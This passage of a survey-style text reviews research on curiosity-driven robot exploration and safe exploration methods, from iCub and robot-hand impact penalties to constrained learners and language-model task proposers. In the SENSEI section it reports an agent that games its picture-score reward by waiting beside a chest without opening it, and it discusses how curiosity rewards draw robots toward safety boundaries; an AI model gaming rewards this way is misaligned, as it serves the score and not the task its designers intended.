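Frank and colleagues write that the iCub frequently touched the table and that its hands hit the surface, but most of these touches were probably close approaches that ended in a push from virtual force fields. They describe these fields as part of a safety layer that pushed the hands away from the tabletop, and the low poses brought a hand or elbow to within two centimetres of it. Some real contact may have occurred when the arm overshot or the geometric model was slightly wrong, but they report no measurements of force or contact.

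Whether a hand stopped against wood or two centimetres above it matters for estimating damage, but the learner received only the pose in which the arm settled. Both outcomes would have earned the same reward if the joints ended up in the same region.

The safety layer's deflections of the arm produced the surprising results. When the layer did not intervene, the arm went where the learner sent it and the reward soon faded. The reward lasted longer when the layer intervened, because the arm ended up somewhere else. The guarded boundary therefore became one of the most rewarding places within reach, and the robot received no penalty for triggering the layer that would discourage it from going there.

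The attraction would probably exist without the layer, since a tight cable or a solid table also stops an arm short of its target. The layer moved the surprising event from the physical limit to a margin in front of it, which is much safer for the cables. It also let the experiment run for two days, whereas an unprotected robot might have broken in the first hour.

A robot that often visits the boundary relies more on its safety layer. The iCub made about 360 movements an hour. If 1% of those movements required an intervention, and the layer failed once in every 100,000 interventions, the expected time to a failure would be about three years of continuous operation. If curiosity raised that share to 10%, the expected time would fall to about four months. These rates are invented, but for any layer whose failures are independent of one another, ten times as many interventions cuts the expected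 time to a failure to a tenth. An engineer who tests a safety layer with ordinary tasks may therefore underestimate how often a curious robot will need it.

### Hazards that fade and hazards that need only one try

Progress rewards correct a fault in prediction-error rewards. The robot that could run into a wall indefinitely would eventually stop, because its predictions of the bounce would no longer improve. The AIBO moved on from each activity, and the iCub's reward for every action declined over time. What a robot learns this way can also make its later behaviour safer. Frank and colleagues expect that if they replaced the curiosity reward with a task reward, the iCub would plan its movements to avoid the regions where the table had made results unreliable.

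This benefit comes only after the robot has gathered experience, because the program cannot detect a fall in error until the robot has tried something more than once, and averaging out the noise takes more tries. With the typical settings that Oudeyer and colleagues used, each estimate of progress draws on about 40 past errors in the same region. Repeated bites at a toy are harmless, but an arm learning how hard it can squeeze a wine glass could break many glasses before the program can tell whether the activity is worth continuing.

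Other harms can happen on the first attempt, before the model has learned enough about the event for interest in it to fade. A hand caught between an arm and a table may break, and a severed cable ends the experiment.

The reward can also return after it has faded. Neural networks that train on new material often lose some of what they learned earlier. If a robot's forward model forgets how a cup tips, its prediction error will rise, and the next few spills will count as progress because they reduce that error again. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own small model partly to avoid such forgetting. A robot with a single large network would need another protection, such as regular training on stored examples of past spills.

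Hou and colleagues ran one test with a fatal hazard, a simulated maze called Lava Crossing. The agent has to explore to find the goal but dies if it steps into lava, and the researchers note that unregulated curiosity can drive it there. Their progress reward reached about the same success rate as the prediction-error reward of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and both did clearly better than the other methods. Success meant reaching the goal, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent died while learning. The result suggests that resistance to noise adds little protection when the danger is permanent and perfectly predictable. Some systems now also use learning progress to choose among written goals, and they too score a goal by improvement, regardless of what pursuing it might damage.

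## Force measurements on a robot hand, and what penalties and constraints change

Experiments on curious robots usually count contacts or measure how far objects move, so they don't show how hard the robot hits them. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) measured force at a robot's fingertips, in simulation and on hardware. They also tried to make the robot gentler by penalizing hard impacts and rewarding curiosity about that penalty.

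### Impacts from surprise alone

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that move the joints through tendons. It had a single block to touch. It sensed its joint positions, joint speeds and fingertip forces, but had no camera. Huang and colleagues defined the impact on a fingertip as the rise in sensed force between one time step and the next:

m(t) = max(0, f(t+1) − f(t))

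Here f(t) is the force at step t, and the hand makes 20 steps a second. If the force at a finger rises from zero to 20 newtons in one step, the impact is 20 newtons. (A newton is about the weight of a small apple.) If the force builds up evenly over two seconds, the impact at each step is only half a newton. The measure detects sudden knocks, but it would not detect the hand slowly crushing a cup.

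In the first simulated experiment, the hand had no task and received only a reward for surprise, a form of prediction-error reward. Five networks predicted the next joint positions, speeds and forces, and the reward was higher when the actual result was less probable under their combined prediction. Over 500,000 training steps, the hardest impact in each rollout (one continuous attempt) was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding a penalty for impacts lowered the range to 0–5 newtons. The researchers concluded that rewarding surprise alone is impractical on real robots if the robot or the objects around it can wear out.

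On the real hand, Huang and colleagues mounted a foam block on a force sensor and gave a task reward for pressing it with more than 5 newtons. For comparison, they ran one agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and another that acted at random. Both hit the block only occasionally and did not learn to press it consistently. Their contacts often included impacts above 5 newtons, but the researchers do not give separate figures for the two agents.

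### Whether curiosity caused the force

The random agent also hit hard, which weakens the claim that curiosity causes hard impacts. In simulation, the researchers plotted the full distribution of impacts but did not include a random agent, so the 5 to 15 newtons have no baseline. Agents with only a task reward quickly learned to press the simulated block, but they also hit it hard, because nothing in the reward favoured building up the force slowly.

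The published distributions also leave out every rollout without an impact, so they show how hard the hand hit the block but not how often. A penalty could halve or double the number of contacts without changing the distribution.

Recording only the hardest impact in each rollout can also make a curious hand score worse than a random one simply because it touched the block more often. Suppose every touch has an independent 5% chance of exceeding 5 newtons, whatever the reward. A rollout with 20 touches then has a 64% chance of at least one impact that hard.

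Curiosity does not always lead to more touching. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, rewarded a simulated gripper for disagreement among its forward models, with no task reward. They calculated the disagreement separately for vision, touch and an internal summary of the robot's state, and varied the weight of each. When touch had no weight, the gripper rarely engaged with the object, because there was enough to be uncertain about in free space. With touch included, it grasped much more often.

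This seems to conflict with the Sawyer arm result, in which the arm touched objects far more often when its reward was model disagreement than when it acted at random. The difference may lie in the available actions. The Sawyer arm could only grasp or push, while the simulated gripper could spend its time waving in the air. How much curiosity leads to contact therefore depends on what else the robot can do and how much of its reward comes from touch.

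Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a surprise reward does not restrain force. Where it also increases the number of contacts, it will probably increase the number of hard ones. Prediction-error rewards are also biased towards large actions, which is another reason to expect harder contacts, but this experiment does not isolate that effect. To isolate it, researchers would have to run curious and random agents on the same hand and record the force of every contact, as well as which rollouts had no contact.

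### A penalty that taught the hand to avoid contact

Any manipulation involves some impact, because a finger has to go from no force to some force. Huang and colleagues therefore made the penalty small for light touches and nearly proportional to the impact for hard ones. For an impact of m newtons on one finger, the penalty is

penalty = −(1 − a) · m, where a = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The number a measures how acceptable an impact is. It is close to 1 for a light touch, 0.5 at 2 newtons and close to 0 for a hard blow. The penalty is 0.12 for a one-newton tap and 4.99 for a five-newton knock. The researchers chose the curve for a by hand. They write that it would ideally express the probability of damage, but they had too little data on damage to estimate that.

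The simulated hand then had to press the block with more than 5 newtons to earn a task reward of 1. It learned to do this quickly with the task reward alone, but with the penalty added it learned to stay away from the block.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an untrained hand succeeds in one of every 200 touches, that success earns a reward of 1, and that each touch incurs a penalty of 0.12. The average touch is worth 0.005 − 0.12 = −0.115, while moving through empty air is worth zero. Training adjusts the policy towards whatever has earned more reward so far, so the hand touches the block less, which also makes it less likely to discover the task reward. A skilled hand could earn the full reward with a total penalty of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3, but the policy never learns that skill. This is called a local optimum, because every small change from the current behaviour makes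 the result worse.

Rewarding general surprise did not solve this problem. The hand could earn that reward without penalty by moving its fingers into unusual positions, and it touched the block only a little. Agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did not learn the task either.

### Curiosity about the penalty

Huang and colleagues' solution was to apply the curiosity objective to the penalty itself. Five networks learned to predict the penalty for each action, and the hand received a reward when the actual penalty differed from their predictions. It received this reward only when the penalty was not zero, so the hand had to touch something to earn it.

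Simply adding this surprise to the penalty would have created a new hazard, because a violent blow with an unexpected result could earn enough to pay for itself. The researchers therefore blended the two:

combined reward = b · surprise + (1 − b) · penalty

The weight b is close to 1 when the penalty is small and close to 0 when it is large. The reward for a light touch therefore comes almost entirely from surprise, while a hard blow is penalized and gets almost no reward for surprise. This gives the hand an incentive to learn exactly what light touches feel like, but for hard ones it only has to learn that they are penalized.

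The table applies the formula to one finger, using one of the researchers' settings and an invented surprise value of 1 for every impact.

| Impact | Penalty alone | Penalty blended with surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | −0.12 | 0.97 |
| 2 newtons | −1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 newtons | −2.64 | −1.85 |
| 5 newtons | −4.99 | −4.97 |

The robot now gets more reward for gentle contact than for no contact, and still gets much less for hard contact. Here, contact starts to reduce the reward somewhere between 2 and 3 newtons. A designer can raise this threshold, which makes tasks easier to learn but increases the average impact.

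With this reward, the simulated hand learned to press the block as quickly as a hand with no penalty, building up the force gradually. Huang and colleagues then made the test harder with a "fragile" block. Any impact above 3 newtons broke it and ended the attempt with a reward of −0.5, while success earned a reward of 5. Since the hand still had to press with more than 5 newtons, it had to spread the increase over at least two time steps, or a tenth of a second.

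The hand with only a task reward now failed completely. It broke the block a few times and learned to avoid it, just as the penalised hand had avoided the ordinary block. Agents with the impact penalty did better, and those that were also curious about the penalty learned fastest. On the real hand, where the block was foam and a software rule defined "breaking", curiosity about the penalty again gave the most consistent learning. The agent rewarded for general surprise kept exploring the hand's movements and struggled with the task.

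The real-hand results come from three runs of each method, with one object and a simple task. The hand also had to gain experience before the method could protect anything, so the researchers withheld the surprise reward for the first 8,000 of 25,000 training steps on hardware, until the networks had learned to predict the penalty reasonably well.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, argue that a gentleness signal for the whole hand is too coarse for skilled manipulation because it does not distinguish which finger touches which part of an object. They also avoid rewards based on force prediction, because forces jump at contact and make such rewards noisy. Their method divides the object's surface into regions and gives a count-based novelty reward for each combination of finger and region. In seven simulated tasks, it achieved higher success rates than the other exploration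 rewards they tested, and the learned skills transferred to real robots.

Once a contact is firm enough to count, extra force doesn't change the reward. This removes any direct incentive to hit harder, but it doesn't discourage hard blows. It also rewards touching every part of an object, including a blade or a hot surface.

### From penalties to limits

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for harm. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) point out that penalties make mistakes less frequent but do not prevent them. They instead train a separate safety policy beforehand in simulation, which takes over when the estimated risk becomes too high. They tested it on a simulated balancing pole and a simulated drone, where doing nothing is unsafe because the pole falls and the drone crashes.

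Constrained exploration puts the same concern into the problem the robot has to solve. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and a limit d on its expected total. The robot then looks for the policy that will

gain the most information, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

No amount of information can compensate for exceeding the limit. The limit is hard to enforce because the robot must estimate whether a policy will exceed it before trying the policy, using a model that is still incomplete.

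*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps a set of models consistent with the data so far and uses model uncertainty along the robot's path as the intrinsic reward. The robot may use a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit under every model in the set.

Suppose five models predict the average number of mugs an arm will break with a certain push. They predict 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30, and the limit is 0.10. The average prediction is 0.072, so a robot that relied on the average would go ahead. ActSafe would rule out the push because the highest prediction, 0.30, exceeds the limit. The arm could instead try a gentler push for which all five predictions are within the limit. If the new data lowers the highest prediction for the harder push to 0.05, the harder push is allowed too. The set of allowed policies expands this way as the robot learns.

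Model uncertainty therefore raises both the reward for an action and the worst-case estimate of its cost. The robot still favors the actions with the most uncertain outcomes, but only among those it can already show to be acceptable. It will often work close to the boundary of that set, much as the iCub kept returning to the limits its safety layer enforced. The protection depends on the accuracy of the models used to set the boundary.

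In simulation, As and colleagues tested ActSafe on a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe had no safety violations. A version that relied on the average model broke the safety limits, and so did OPAX, an existing method that seeks model uncertainty without any constraint. In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the possible states well, but OPAX left the safe region. This is evidence that an agent rewarded for information will cross a safety boundary if nothing constrains it. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with a lower task reward than the other two methods.

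For tasks that used camera images, ActSafe first let the robot collect 200,000 steps of data without enforcing the limit, because the worst-case estimates of a neural network with random initial weights are meaningless. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limits much less than the methods it was compared with. The warm-up does no damage in a simulator, but on a real arm it would include the early mistakes that the method is supposed to prevent.

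### A race car with a cautious fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies constrained exploration to hardware with a method called SOOPER. It starts with a conservative policy that performs poorly but is known to be safe. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to the conservative policy. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over.

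Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already used 6. If the pessimistic estimate of an exploratory action's future cost is 3, the total is 9 and the robot may try it. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the conservative policy acts instead. The estimate includes everything that happens after the action because the check must come while the conservative policy can still keep the robot within the limit.

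The exploring policy trains in a learned model of the world, where an episode ends when the conservative policy would have taken over. The robot is then credited with a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This gives the robot an incentive, which the iCub lacked, to find better routes that do not trigger a takeover. In SOOPER's simulated tests, takeovers became less frequent during training. When episodes did not end early, the robot continued to incur high costs.

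In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It received commands 60 times a second. The conservative policy came from a simple physics simulator. Across five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the conservative policy. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a conservative policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

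These are good results for a fast machine with delayed controls and sensors, but they concern a robot that has to avoid contact. The limit on expected cost, like the one in URSA, also does not rule out an occasional collision. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states and learning without resets as unsolved problems.

### Pushing cans of unknown weight

A household robot often has to touch things whose properties it does not know. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, set up this problem with containers that look identical but differ in mass and balance. To get its hand to the other side of a table, the robot must push some containers aside without tipping any too far.

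For each container, the robot uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction together with its uncertainty. The prediction is how dangerous a given position of the hand would be, and depends mainly on how far the container would tip. From this the robot calculates a pessimistic and an optimistic value:

pessimistic = prediction + β · uncertainty

optimistic = prediction − β · uncertainty

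A larger β makes the robot more cautious. Suppose the limit is 18 degrees, β is 2 and the uncertainty is 3 degrees. A position with a predicted tilt of 8 degrees has a pessimistic value of 14, so the robot is allowed to go there. At a predicted 15 degrees, the pessimistic value is 21 and the optimistic value is 9. The robot isn't allowed to go there yet, but the position could still be safe, so the robot gathers data at permitted positions nearby. At a predicted 26 degrees, even the optimistic value is over the limit, and the robot looks for another way.

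Here the robot investigates an uncertain position only if it might open a route to the goal, whereas ActSafe's first phase seeks uncertainty for its own sake. A robot that explores only to reach a goal has less reason to push a container that is not in its path.

In simulation, Shinde and colleagues ran each version 55 times across 11 arrangements of containers weighing between 0.25 and 5 kilograms. A version that ignored the randomness of the pushes exceeded the limit in 28 runs and reached the goal safely in 20. When the robot allowed for some randomness, it exceeded the limit in 2 runs and succeeded in 45. With a larger allowance, it never exceeded the limit and succeeded in 42 runs, though zero violations in 55 runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 5%. In all these tests, the robot also took slightly more risk each time it found nowhere left to explore, by reducing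 β to a minimum of 1.45.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm with a spatula pushed Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam, while a camera measured how far each can tipped. In one easy arrangement and one with the cans closer together, the arm reached the other side and kept every can within the tipping limit. An arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over, but that is an easy baseline to beat because it made no attempt to be careful. The result is best read as a demonstration that a real arm can learn about unknown objects by pushing them cautiously.

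### What the robot must know beforehand

All of these methods replace dangerous experience with prior knowledge, and they differ in the form it takes.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty with curiosity about it (Huang and colleagues) | Touch sensors and a curve for how acceptable each impact is | Hand pressing a foam block |
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | A definition of cost, and at least one safe policy or a period of unrestricted data collection | None |
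| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A conservative policy that stays within the limit under every plausible model | Race car avoiding tyres |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer (Shinde and colleagues) | A safe starting area, a way to measure danger, and estimates of how random the pushes are and how quickly danger changes with position | Arm pushing weighted cans |

The mathematical guarantees for ActSafe and SOOPER also require that similar states and actions have similar results, and that the true behaviour of the world lies within the range of the robot's models. Neural networks do not ensure either condition, so in practice the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

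### Unfamiliar objects

Each kind of prior knowledge may be wrong for an unfamiliar object. A penalty curve that suits a foam block may be far too permissive for an egg. The designer can't choose the right curve without knowing what the object is, and a robot that learns from damage would have to break some eggs to learn the curve for them.

Pessimism has a different weakness. If the robot's models are highly uncertain about an object, the worst-case estimate may rule out every possible touch. The robot would then learn nothing, like the penalised hand, which was perfectly gentle. If the object resembles something familiar, the models may be wrong without being uncertain, which is when the constraint protects the robot least. For example, five models all trained on plastic cups may predict that a thin glass one will survive a squeeze. Because their predictions agree, the worst-case estimate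 is low and the constraint permits the squeeze.

The methods also depend on danger rising gradually, so that mild readings come before severe ones. They suit tipping well because a can leans by five degrees before it leans by twenty, and the camera can follow the change. Even so, Shinde and colleagues had to add a penalty for being close to a can so that the danger score would not change too abruptly for the Gaussian process. Brittle objects give much less warning. A glass under nine newtons may look the same as it did under one, then crack at ten. A robot that tightens its grip in small steps will still discover the limit only by breaking the glass, unless it stops for some other reason.

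Objects can also damage each other. Shinde and colleagues ignore contact between containers, so their method would not account for a heavy can that slides safely across the table and pushes a light one off the far edge. To include such effects, the robot would have to model many more combinations of positions, and the computation for a Gaussian process already grows with the cube of the number of data points.

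A fixed cap on motor force would make the first touch of any object safer, and it needs no model. Huang and colleagues explain that a cap is not enough on its own because it has to allow for the most forceful moment of any task, such as turning a stiff lever, and the robot could then use that much force at every other moment too. A lower cap for objects the robot has never handled would avoid this, but the robot would first have to recognise that an object is new to it, which is difficult when a thin glass looks like a plastic cup.

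## How novelty enters task lists written by language models

A language model that proposes written tasks for a robot, such as "put the sponge in the sink", is not rewarded for a forward model's errors. If its lists drift towards spills and breakages, they must have another cause, which could be the text the model learned from, the wording of its prompt, a record of earlier tasks, a score for how interesting a task is, or a measure of the robot's progress.

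### The proposal loop

A typical system describes the scene in words, and the language model proposes tasks that suit the description. A filter removes unsuitable tasks, the executor attempts the rest, and a program or a second model scores the results. The results go into the prompt for the next round. AutoRT and PlayWorld run this kind of loop on physical robots, but researchers developed many of the ideas in games and simulators.

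*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built for the video game Minecraft. The program lists what the player is carrying, which blocks and creatures are nearby, and which tasks the player has completed or failed. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, uses this list to propose one task and writes code to carry it out. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. After four failed attempts, the system records the task as failed and moves on.

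The description limits what a language model can take into account when it proposes tasks. Wang and colleagues added information to the prompt gradually and left out the player's health until the player had completed 15 tasks, so GPT-4 proposed the first 15 without that information. A description of a kitchen could similarly list a kettle but not its temperature.

The loop also pushes less strongly towards novelty than a curiosity reward does. Training on a curiosity reward adjusts a policy over thousands of attempts towards whatever scores highest. A language model asked for a new task writes a plausible one, which is seldom the strangest task possible.

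### Ordinary tasks from ordinary text

Language models learn from human writing, in which people wash cups more often than they push forks into sockets, so without further instructions a model will tend to propose ordinary tasks. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) showed a version of GPT-4 a picture of a simulated robot arm at a desk and asked what would be useful and interesting for it to explore. The answer included grasping and stacking objects, pressing buttons, sorting by colour, and moving around the table without knocking anything over. It also included testing different grips and forces, which is harmless with the plastic-looking blocks in the picture but could break a glass.

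Ordinary tasks can still be dangerous. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to propose tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and compared them with randomly generated tasks. One of the random tasks was to pick up an egg and break it. In a published example, GPT-4 proposed slicing a potato with a knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The potato task is more sensible than the egg task, but a robot would have to handle a knife to do it. These single examples illustrate the difference between GPT-4's tasks and random ones but don't measure it.

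This preference favours what is common in text, so it works against novelty, and it rewards neither surprise nor progress. Watching static, spilling a drink and breaking a cup would all rank low as tasks. However, text is an imperfect guide to how often things happen, because people write more about accidents than about routine events.

Several recent studies suggest that language models do not seek out the unfamiliar much on their own. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used games in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Basic language models did less directed exploration than people, meaning that they less often chose an option because they knew little about it. They also made more random choices. Letting the models reason before answering increased directed exploration, but even these models did almost none when the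 payoffs changed over time.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners handled tasks better. In most of the 30 runs, an agent settled on one partner within the first few rounds, often the worse one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested agents whose only task was to explore freely and gather useful information. Open-source models explored little, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards only finished tasks.

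In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan and Xie (2025) compared language models with people at Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, though OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better. The other models relied mainly on uncertainty to choose combinations, whereas people also considered which elements would open up more possibilities. Relying on uncertainty is harmless in the game, but in a kitchen it could favour untried combinations such as a fork and a microwave.

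These results count against the idea that a language model's own curiosity shapes the task list. They are weak evidence about robots, because the agents chose among safe options in games and text. The models in the 2025 studies are also much less capable than current ones, and the effect of reasoning suggests newer models may explore more.

### Prompts that request novelty

Designers can use a prompt to ask for novelty that a language model does not supply by itself. Wang and colleagues' prompt for Voyager includes the lines "The next task should be novel and interesting. I should look for rare resources". It also discourages repeating tasks and sets the overall aim of discovering and accomplishing as many diverse things as possible. The researchers describe this approach as a form of novelty search within the prompt.

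The prompt also instructs GPT-4 not to propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player should keep exploring. In Minecraft, monsters appear in the dark and a shelter is the usual protection. The designers therefore ruled out a safety precaution to encourage new discoveries, although nothing in the prompt encourages danger for its own sake.

Voyager did well by its own measure, finding 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods in the comparison. Replacing GPT-4's proposals with a random sequence of tasks cut the number of items by 93%, largely because some tasks are too hard to attempt out of order. The prompt therefore also requires that the next task not be too hard. This rules out hopeless tasks, but not easy ones that are dangerous.

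Item counts and distances do not measure how much risk the player took. Wang and colleagues call Minecraft a safe and harmless environment and write that people would need to add safety constraints to use the method on physical robots.

When a prompt asks for novel tasks, the language model favors rare ones, judging rarity from the list of completed tasks and from what it has learned about the world. It does not matter whether the result would surprise the robot. "Watch the static on the television", "pour milk on the floor" and "break a cup" could each pass as a new task once. After a task is on the completed list, the prompt discourages repeating it, even though each splash of milk is different and would still earn a prediction-error reward.

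### Archives that reject familiar tasks

A prompt has room for only part of a long history, so some systems store past tasks in an archive and check each new proposal against it. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses such an archive to create tasks for a simulated robot that can drive, turn and jump. The system picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for a new but learnable task. A language model then writes code for the simulated world and the task reward. Before training starts, the system compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.

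Faldor and colleagues ran this process for 200 rounds, starting from three tasks. To save time, they skipped the training and assumed that the robot could learn every task. None of the initial tasks contained moving objects, but many later ones had moving objects such as platforms, levers and obstacles. Removing the archive made the tasks significantly less varied, as did removing the requests and checks for interesting tasks, though they ran each version only three times.

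In shorter runs with real training, the archive also made tasks easier when the robot failed. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing objects. This kept the tasks within the robot's abilities. A simulated robot is not damaged when it falls off a platform, but a physical robot could master a task that damages it a little every time.

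This archive rewards rarity, as the archive in novelty search does, but it compares written tasks and code instead of robots' behavior. If a robot drops a cup while carrying it to the sink, the archive records a failed attempt to carry a cup. The broken pieces do not make another drop more attractive, although they could under a novelty reward based on camera images.

Acts of deliberate damage, such as breaking a cup or spilling a drink, can each enter the archive as new tasks, and so can watching static. Whether the archive then accepts similar tasks depends on how the system measures similarity. It blocks "spill milk on the carpet" if that counts as a repeat of "spill water on the tiles". Otherwise, there could be a long series of spills.

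### Scores for interesting tasks

A robot rewarded for learning progress could keep learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways forever, because it would make measurable progress each time. Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI to avoid this by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001, so the agent rarely practises it.

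They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, in the grid world BabyAI, and in a simulated kitchen in AI2-THOR. In Crafter they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. They counted a task as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

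| How the system chose tasks | Crafter | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and interestingness | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The scores helped the agents learn, but the experiments could not show whether interesting tasks are also dangerous. Zhang and colleagues removed the part of Crafter that involves surviving enemies and finding food. The kitchen prompt lists a knife, a kettle and a stove burner, and one of the states an object can have is "broken". Under its rules, tasks should be learnable, different from earlier ones, diverse and worth learning, but no rule mentions safety. Breaking an egg would be easy to learn and for the program to check.

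An interestingness score differs from a novelty reward mainly in requiring that a task be worth learning. A language model would probably reject watching television static or spilling things for no purpose, because neither is worth learning. It might accept breaking an egg or cutting with a knife, because cooks do both. The score therefore protects better against useless damage than against the risks of useful skills.

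Such scores match human judgement better on some subjects than on others. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) used GPT-4o to choose the more interesting image in a pair, and a method based on its choices outperformed earlier ones at estimating how interesting people find everyday images. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), how interesting people found maths problems was only weakly related to how difficult they found them, but language models usually rated difficult problems as more interesting. The models' ratings also failed to reflect how much people differ. Neither study covered physical tasks, but if the same bias applied to them, carrying a brimming cup would score higher than carrying a half-full one.

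### A picture rating combined with uncertainty

SENSEI, a system by Sancaktar and colleagues, applies the idea to images instead of written tasks and gives the rating directly to the robot as a reward. The researchers first let a simulated robot explore and collect pictures. GPT-4 compared pairs of these pictures and chose the more interesting one. A small network learned from these choices to score each picture, so the robot could explore without querying GPT-4.

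One test used Robodesk, a simulated arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. The team asked GPT-4 about 200,000 pairs, seen from two camera angles, and kept the 69.7% for which the answers from both angles agreed. The reward combines the picture score with disagreement between several forward models:

- reward = picture score, if the score is below the top quarter of recent scores
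- reward = 0.1 · picture score + disagreement, if it is in the top quarter

The numbers in this example are invented. When the arm waves in empty air, the picture score is 0.3, and so is the reward, however uncertain the next movement is. When the arm holds a cup, the score rises to 0.8, which is in the top quarter. Keeping the cup still gives a disagreement of 0.1 and a reward of 0.18, while tilting it gives a disagreement of 0.7 and a reward of 0.78. The picture score leads the robot to the object, and model uncertainty then rewards it for trying something whose result it cannot yet predict.

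In three runs of a million exploration steps each, SENSEI handled most of the objects more often than two comparison methods. Plan2Explore, which rewarded disagreement alone, mostly stretched the arm, sometimes pushing a block off the table. The other method used random network distillation and mostly moved the arm around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons.

Part of this result came from the instructions, in which the team had told GPT-4 that holding or pushing objects was interesting and that stretching the arm was not. However, the robot touched the relevant objects about as often when GPT-4 worked from its own description of the scene, so the preference for handling objects did not depend on the researchers' hints. The count includes any movement of an object above a low speed, so it does not distinguish a careful grasp from a blow.

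In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the team compared the full reward with the picture score alone. In one task, the agent had to find a key and use it to open a chest, which ended the episode. With the score alone, the agent often brought the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, collecting reward without opening it. The picture score does not fade with repetition, because the network that computes it stays fixed during exploration. When disagreement was added to the reward, the agent opened the chest much more often. A later task policy that started from SENSEI's forward model also learned faster than one that started from the Plan2Explore model.

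A broken cup could also keep scoring highly. If GPT-4 ranked pictures with fragments above others, the robot would get a high picture score whenever fragments were in view, even the hundredth time. The ranking would depend on the prompt, since fragments could look like an interesting event or a failure. An unfolding spill would probably score highly at first, both because it is an event and because the forward models disagree about where the liquid will go. Static should score low on both counts once the models have seen enough of it.

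Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that this kind of guidance could make exploration safer, because aimless interactions can cause damage. That is plausible for a robot that would otherwise swing its arm at random. But their simulated robot spent more time in contact with objects, and the experiments did not measure force or damage.

### Learning progress on written goals

A system can also choose among written goals by estimating which ones the agent is getting better at. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, do this with a language model that learns to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. They define progress as

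progress = |predicted success rate now − predicted success rate earlier|

The vertical bars mean that a fall in the success rate counts as much as a rise, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. The system usually picks goals in proportion to their progress but sometimes picks them at random.

They tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text-only world in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible with the objects provided, and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goals. No other method did so without people first sorting the goals into groups. For goals the agent had never tried, the method's predictions had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

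On a robot, this reward would give little weight to static on a screen. The goal "look at the screen" always succeeds and "predict the next picture" always fails, so neither shows progress. "Tip the cup over" would earn a reward only until the robot could do it reliably. Sensible goals that are hard to master pose a more persistent risk. If a robot's success at carrying a full cup rises from 30% to 50%, its progress of 0.2 is high, but half of the attempts still end in a spill or a breakage.

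OMNI's version of learning progress favours such goals even more strongly. Before comparing success rates, Zhang and colleagues transform each rate p with the formula

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1 · (1 − 2p))

An improvement in success rate from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, while one from 80% to 90% counts as 0.015, about a thirteenth as much. This weighting is sensible in a simulator because successes at hard tasks are rare and valuable. On a physical robot, it would direct practice towards tasks that still fail at least four times out of five.

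Counting a fall in success as progress could also make a robot repeat a task after an accident has damaged it. If a damaged gripper reduces the success rate for lifting mugs from 90% to 40%, the system would count this as progress of 0.5 and make the robot lift more mugs.

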